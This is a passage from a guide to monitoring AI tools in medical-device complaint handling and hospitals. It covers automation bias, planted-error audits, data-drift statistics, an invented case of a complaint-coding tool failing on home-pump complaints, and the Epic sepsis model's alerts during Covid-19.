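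The company should also compare the start and end of a shift. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* describes 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed near 40% all day. The researchers suspect that doctors tired of the alerts. Their analysis adjusted for the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so a chart of that time alone might not have revealed the problem.

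### Acceptance by user group

Over-reliance may be concentrated among newer staff. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers correctly rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with AI, compared with 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Nine readers are too few to estimate the size of the difference between groups, but the result is a reason to look for one.

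At the pump company, agency reviewers might accept 98% of codes while permanent staff accept 95%. Agency reviewers may trust the tool too much or feel unable to contradict it, or supervisors may give them easier complaints. Suppose both groups catch 80% of errors and reject 1% of right codes, and the tool is wrong on 1% of the agency reviewers' complaints and 5% of the permanent staff's. Agency reviewers would then accept 98.2% of codes and permanent staff 95.0%, although both groups are equally careful. Planted errors make the comparison fair if the software assigns them to both groups at random.

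### Signs of use outside the intended use

Misuse can also lower the override rate. Suppose the service department starts sending engineers' repair notes through the tool, 3,000 a month, and uses the codes without review. If the log counts every unchanged code as accepted, the 271 overrides are divided by 13,500 outputs, and the rate falls from 2.6% to 2.0%. That is below the control limit, although neither the tool nor the reviewers have changed.

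The company can look for misuse by charting the share of inputs that don't match the tool's approved uses. Signs include a new department or user role, an untested language, a product that did not exist when the company tested the tool, and text that is much longer than usual or full of part numbers. If this share rises from 0.5% to 20%, someone may have found an unapproved use for the tool. The rise could also have an innocent cause, such as a new template that makes ordinary complaints look unusual or an approved pilot that nobody added to the list. A reviewer can usually find the cause by reading 20 of the unusual inputs and asking the people who sent them.

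Such a chart covers only the company's own tool. If a reviewer pastes complaints into a public chatbot, the log will record nothing. The AI-written documents in the FDA's warning letter probably wouldn't have appeared in such a log either. Managers have to ask staff which AI tools they use, and will get honest answers only if staff don't expect punishment.

### The objection that this is surveillance

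Staff may reasonably object to measures that record how fast they work and which mistakes they make, and to planted errors that deliberately deceive them. Fear can also distort the data. People will leave complaints open on the screen while they do something else if the company punishes fast reviews, and they will reject correct codes if it sets a target for overrides.

Blaming individuals would often be unfair as well. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so deferring to advice is not limited to careless staff. Allan Tucker, another professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that people may find it safer to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it.

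Monthly results for one person are also very unreliable. With ten reviewers, each sees about five planted errors a month. A reviewer who catches 80% in the long run will catch two or fewer of five in about 6% of months. Even if all ten are that careful, at least one will look careless in almost half of months.

The company can avoid much of this by reporting results only for groups and collecting no more data than it needs. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, which sets out a minimum log that includes overrides by user group without requiring excessive data. The company could also replace reviewers' names with codes, as Chanda and colleagues did with physicians' names. In that study, the coordinators kept the key in a password-protected file. At the pump company, someone outside the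 reviewers' line of management could keep the key.

The company should tell staff in advance that it plants errors, why, and who sees the results. This need not weaken the test. Reviewers can't tell which errors are planted, so any extra care they take will extend to real complaints too. Before starting, the company should consult staff representatives and check local employment law. Afterwards, it should tell reviewers which errors they missed.

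If results are completely anonymous, nobody can help a reviewer who has stopped reading. Some hospitals accept individual monitoring for this reason. Zhou's endoscopy unit reports each doctor's detection rates and inspection times, and helps those with low rates improve. The pump company could let reviewers see their own results privately, and allow the keyholder to identify someone only after a year of poor results. By then the reviewer would have seen about 60 planted errors, enough to distinguish a lasting problem from a bad month.

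## Comparing the records, finding the cause and acting

The pump company can use the results of planted errors to explain a fall in overrides, and it can use its other records in the same way to explain changes in one another. It should therefore plot all its series on one page, with the same months along the bottom, and mark every software update, new product, staffing change and new form.

### Where the records agree and where they clash

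Agreement between two series is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. Overrides, reviewers' reports to the software team and many deviations all depend on what reviewers notice. If reviewers stop reading, all three can fall together, so their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence. The blind audit doesn't depend on reviewers, so its agreement with these records is stronger evidence.

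The records may also seem to disagree by chance. If the tool's error rate is still 2%, a monthly audit of 400 codes will find 12 or more errors about one month in nine, while overrides stay flat. The company should look for an explanation only when at least one series has crossed its limit.

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Audited errors up, overrides flat | Tool is worse and reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors; auditor is stricter | Have another specialist recode audited cases blind; plant errors |
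| Overrides up, audited errors flat | Reviewers reject more right codes; coding rules have changed and the audit still uses the old ones | Blindly check 100 overridden codes; read the reasons |
| Overrides down, audited errors flat | Reviewers catch fewer errors or reject fewer right codes | Plant errors; check accepted codes |
| Overrides and audited errors both up | Tool is worse, or the complaints are harder | Split by version, site and kind of complaint |
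| Flags down, complaints flat | Tool misses cases; data feed is broken; fewer injuries | Send known cases through the live form; reread more unflagged complaints |
| Flags up, confirmed flags flat | More false alarms | Compare old and new inputs; review the threshold |
| Reports about the tool up, audited errors flat | Publicity, a new button or one keen reporter; a kind of error the audit doesn't cover | Count reporters and serious errors; read the reports |
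| "Human error" deviations up, planted-error catches flat | Tool makes more errors, so more get past equally careful reviewers | Look at the blind audit; recode the deviations |
| Inputs changed, audited errors flat | Harmless change; too few of the new cases in the audit | Audit the new kind of input separately |
| Inputs flat, audited errors up | New coding rules, a software change or a stricter auditor | Check the change log; rerun a fixed test set |

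### Adding statistics on the tool's inputs

The last two patterns need a record of what goes into the tool. The company can chart the length, language, product and author of every complaint without any reference answers. A control chart suits a single share, such as the share of complaints that patients write. For a whole set of categories, analysts often use the population stability index (PSI):

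PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share)

The PSI measures how big a change is, while the control chart tests whether chance could explain it. If patients' share of complaints rises from 3% to 17%, the PSI is 0.26. A rule of thumb from credit scoring is that a PSI above 0.25 means a large change and one below 0.1 means a small one. A rise from 3% to 9% gives a PSI of only 0.07, even though chance is very unlikely to produce that rise in 10,500 complaints.

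The choice of method matters. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) compares several methods on artificial shifts of four sizes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one measurement before and after a shift, detected 30% of the smallest shifts and 90% of the largest. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares many measurements at once, detected no shifts of any size, yet two Canadian teams used it successfully on hospital data. A company should test each method on its own old data with known changes inserted.

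A model can stay accurate when its inputs change, and the simplest reason is that the changed input has little effect on its predictions. Noori and colleagues describe a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, that uses 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in one blood test, and staff traced it to a new testing kit introduced that March. The test carried little weight in the model, but the same change in a more important test could have altered patients' scores.

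Accuracy can also hold because the model handles the new cases well. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group. When Covid-19 arrived, the drift detector picked up the change in the images after a delay, but the model's average AUC across 14 findings barely moved. An average can hide a decline in one finding, and when the researchers shifted the data artificially, the scores for single findings moved more than the averages. The reference answers came from software that read radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have affected that software too.

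Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift, but a hospital cares about drift mainly because it may harm performance, so a stable AUC is partly good news. Their stronger argument is that an audit sample can go out of date. If the pump company kept auditing only hospital complaints after patients began to write in, its error rate would look stable however the AI handled the patients' complaints. The detector also needed many cases. With 4,000 images, it detected the shift when extra male patients made up 40% of the sample, but with 500 it detected no shift of any size the researchers tried.

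Some input changes cause harm. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a heart test, a shift detector found no shift. At another hospital, the numbers of two other blood tests changed. The detector detected both changes, and the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Boston hospital's move to a new system of diagnosis codes changed the models' inputs and performance together.

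Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same, as when the pump company changed its code for leaking connectors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test in which researchers altered only the correct answers in data on loan defaults. Every measure that worked without those answers stayed exactly at its baseline, because such measures use only the inputs and the model's outputs, which had not changed.

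A rise in errors also doesn't show which kind of drift caused it. In *What Changed?* (2026), detectors that monitored a model's errors gave alarms even when only the inputs had changed, which implied that the model needed retraining. The paper counts that advice as wrong because the relation between inputs and answers hadn't changed. In practice, retraining can still help in such cases, since a tool trained on few complaints from patients may well improve with more of them, even if the right codes are the same.

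### Six months in which two series disagree

The figures below are invented. In February, the pump company launches its home pump and sends complaints about it to a new desk of agency reviewers. A new specialist also takes over the monthly audit. The CUSUM uses the same settings as before and signals above 6.

| Month | Inputs written by patients | Errors in 400 audited codes | CUSUM | Override rate |
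|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3% | 8 | 0 | 2.6% |
| February | 9% | 12 | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| March | 13% | 14 | 2.8 | 2.7% |
| April | 17% | 16 | 7.2 | 2.6% |
| May | 9% | 12 | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| June | 3% | 7 | 0 | 2.6% |

The CUSUM signals in April, and the company resets it. The manager of the complaint desks blames the new specialist for marking too strictly, because more than 10,000 human decisions a month show no change. The software team suspects the tool. The investigation has five steps.

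To confirm the data, investigators first check that the definition of an error, the sampling and the denominator are the same as in January. The previous specialist then recodes the 42 complaints from February to April that the new specialist marked as tool errors, mixed with 42 that the new specialist marked as correct, without seeing the earlier codes. The previous specialist agrees on 40 of the 42 errors, so stricter marking by the new specialist explains very little of the rise.

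**Splitting the errors by version, site and user shows that they are concentrated at one desk.** The tool's version has not changed since November. The home-pump desk had 20 errors in 122 audited codes (16%), and the other desks had 22 in 1,078 (2%). Auditors judge the tool's original code, so the agency reviewers can't have caused these errors. According to the log, those reviewers caught only 2 of the 20, while reviewers at the other desks caught 18 of 22.

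This explains why the records conflict. In April, the tool miscodes about 240 of the 1,500 home-pump complaints. The agency reviewers change 24 of those codes and about 13 that were correct, so their override rate is 2.5%, almost the same as at the other desks.

The tool still gives a fixed test set of 400 old hospital complaints the same codes as it did in November. This makes an unannounced software change unlikely, but the set doesn't test how the tool handles complaints about home pumps.

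**Investigators should compare old and new inputs.** Most of the new complaints come from patients, whose wording differs from nurses'. Investigators should also ask what else changed. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) provides a checklist covering technology, patients and settings, and behaviour. Its examples include a routine software update that redefines a variable, a merger that brings in rural patients, and payment rules that lead doctors to record a diagnosis more often.

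In **user interviews**, the agency reviewers explain that their code list covers only hospital pumps. Their supervisor had also told them, wrongly, that the software team had tested the tool on home-pump complaints. Interviews work well at this stage because investigators know by then what to ask, but if patients may be in danger, someone should talk to users on the first day.

The investigators record the origin of the errors as "data", because the inputs were outside the tool's intended use. They record the reason nobody stopped the errors as "procedure". The input chart had crossed its limit in February, two months before the CUSUM signalled. That alone did not show that accuracy had fallen, but if the company had then audited 100 home-pump complaints, it would have expected about 16 errors instead of 2. Input statistics are most useful for choosing which records to audit.

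### Choosing what to do

The company's first job is to limit the harm, which it can do before it fully understands the cause. The right long-term fix depends on the cause.

| Action | When it fits | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain users | Tool is as accurate as before, but people miss more errors or misuse it | Whether the workload, screen or instructions are the real problem |
| Change a threshold | Tool still ranks cases well but flags too many or too few | Misses and workload at the new threshold, on recent cases |
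| Restrict the tool | Errors come from one site or kind of input | Whether software can reliably recognise those cases |
| Pause the tool | Serious harm is possible, or alerts overwhelm staff | Who will do the work in the meantime |
| Return to an earlier version | The decline began with an update | The earlier version's accuracy on recent cases |
| Update the tool | It lacks examples of new inputs, or the right answers have changed | Accuracy on new and old cases that developers did not use |

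A company that pauses its AI tool needs another way to do the work. If the pump company switched off the flags, someone would have to read all 10,500 complaints for possible injuries. At a minute each, that would take 175 hours a month, more than one full-time job. Yousef and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results should trigger a warning and which should stop the tool, and planning how to return to an earlier version.

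It also has to be clear who can act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between people who correct single outputs, people who can retrain or redesign a system, and compliance staff who can insist on such changes. They warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. At the pump company, a reviewer can correct a code but can't stop the tool, so the safety specialist should have authority to pause it without waiting for a monthly meeting.

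A customer often can't repair a tool supplied by an outside developer. MHRA's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, guidance from the British regulator of medicines and devices, tells health organisations to report concerns to the developer and to the regulator's Yellow Card scheme. Health organisations must also assess the effect of any update the developer proposes.

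Misdiagnosing drift can lead to a harmful remedy. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, an August 2026 review, cites research in which people mistook a change in the inputs for a change in how common a disease was. Adjusting the model's probabilities for the wrong change made them less accurate. The review also notes that Subasri and colleagues' model did better during the pandemic when a detected shift triggered retraining, but that this doesn't justify continual updates without change control.

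A pre-approved change plan sets out which parts of the tool may change, what data developers may use, which tests the new version must pass and how to reverse the change. The company can make any update within those limits without a new approval each time. For medical devices, the FDA can authorise such a plan, which it calls a predetermined change control plan. The plan could cover adding home-pump complaints to the training data, but it would not cover letting the tool close complaints by itself.

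The pump company restricts the tool. From 11 May, reviewers code home-pump complaints by hand with a new list of codes. The safety specialist also rereads the home-pump complaints since February that the tool did not flag, because a tool that misinterprets patients' wording may have missed their injuries too. Meanwhile, the software team starts work on an update.

### Checking that the remedy worked

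The number of errors usually falls after an alarm even if nobody does anything. Suppose the true rate is still 2%, or about 8 errors a month, and chance produces 17 in one month. The company retrains its reviewers, finds about 8 errors the next month and credits the training. To avoid this mistake, it should choose the measure, the target and the date of the check before it applies the remedy. If several sites have the same problem, it can also apply the remedy at some of them first and compare their results with the others.

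In the invented example, the number of errors found in the audit of the tool's codes falls to 7 in June. If the tool were still getting 4% wrong, the chance of finding so few would be about 1%. But the drop shows only that the company has stopped giving the tool the hardest complaints. The override rate doesn't help, because it never showed the problem.

The company judges the CAPA by whether the codes in the files are now right. In April, about 15% of the final codes for home pumps were wrong. In May, the company decides that a blind check of 200 hand-coded complaints should find no more than 10 errors. At the old rate, it would have found about 30. The June check finds 6. The true rate could still be from about 1% to 6%, so the company repeats the check in July and August before it closes the CAPA.

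The company needs to test the updated tool before using it on home pump complaints again. It can run the tool silently for a month and compare its codes with blind reference answers. It should also rerun the old hospital complaints, in case the update has made the tool less accurate on them. Once the tool is back in use, the company can plant errors to check whether the agency reviewers now catch the tool's mistakes.

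### The University of Michigan's sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems. Karandeep Singh, who led the committee that oversaw the hospital's clinical AI, explains in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, a university article, that the model scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours from 0 to 100. The hospital used a threshold of 6 for its alerts.

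In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused the alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, including Singh, called them spurious and argued that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They aligned the hospitals' figures by the week of the first Covid-19 case.

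| Weeks from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still within its earlier range of 863 to 983 a day, but the share of patients with an alert had already risen above its earlier range. Charting the share instead of the number could have given a week's extra warning.

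Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise without any fault in the model. If the hospitals had lost only patients who never triggered alerts, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. The further rise to 21% required 410 more alerts a day. These could have been correct warnings about very ill people or false alarms caused by Covid-19 fevers. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so their figures don't show which.

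The pause was still reasonable. Nurses can't act on more alerts than they have time for, even correct ones, and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. But pausing the alerts also stops the correct ones, and neither paper reports what happened to patients afterwards. Checking a random sample of 100 alerts against patients' records would have helped show how many were correct, though few hospitals had staff to spare that month.

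The model also had a problem that predated the pandemic. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) describes the independent test mentioned earlier, in which the model predicted sepsis poorly, with a score of 0.63, across 38,455 Michigan hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. A monitoring system that compared April 2020 with the previous winter would have taken that poor performance as its baseline, so monitoring for drift can't replace a local test before a tool goes live.

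Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. All four had used the original model for live alerts until they switched, so Michigan's pause was temporary. After the switch, the old version ran silently alongside the new one, so the two could be compared on the same patients. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

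The results also show why a threshold may not transfer between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need to set the new version's threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need 37. At Michigan's setting, only 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, shows that measured performance also depends on the denominator. In its test, the new version had an AUC of 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

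In a statement quoted by the health reporter Anuja Vaidya, Epic agrees that hospitals should test such models locally. But Wong, Currey and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

### How many hospitals monitor their AI tools

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 national survey of American hospitals. Among those that used predictive AI, 79% had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, and 58% had done so for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know whether they had, which leaves about 3% that reported doing none.

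These figures probably overstate how many hospitals could detect drift. A single check one month after launch would count as "evaluation or monitoring", just as a monthly blind audit would. Hospitals described their own practice, and only about half of those invited replied. The 18% may be more informative, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Luis and colleagues write that monitoring in practice often relies on informal feedback, audits of past cases and incident reports.

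Use of AI has also grown since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The share using generative AI had more than doubled in a year, to 77%, and 73% used AI to write up consultations. The 2024 question about monitoring covered only predictive AI, so its 79% does not include checks on the AI that writes up consultations. The surveys also do not cover drug and device makers, which may use AI to sort complaints or grade deviations.
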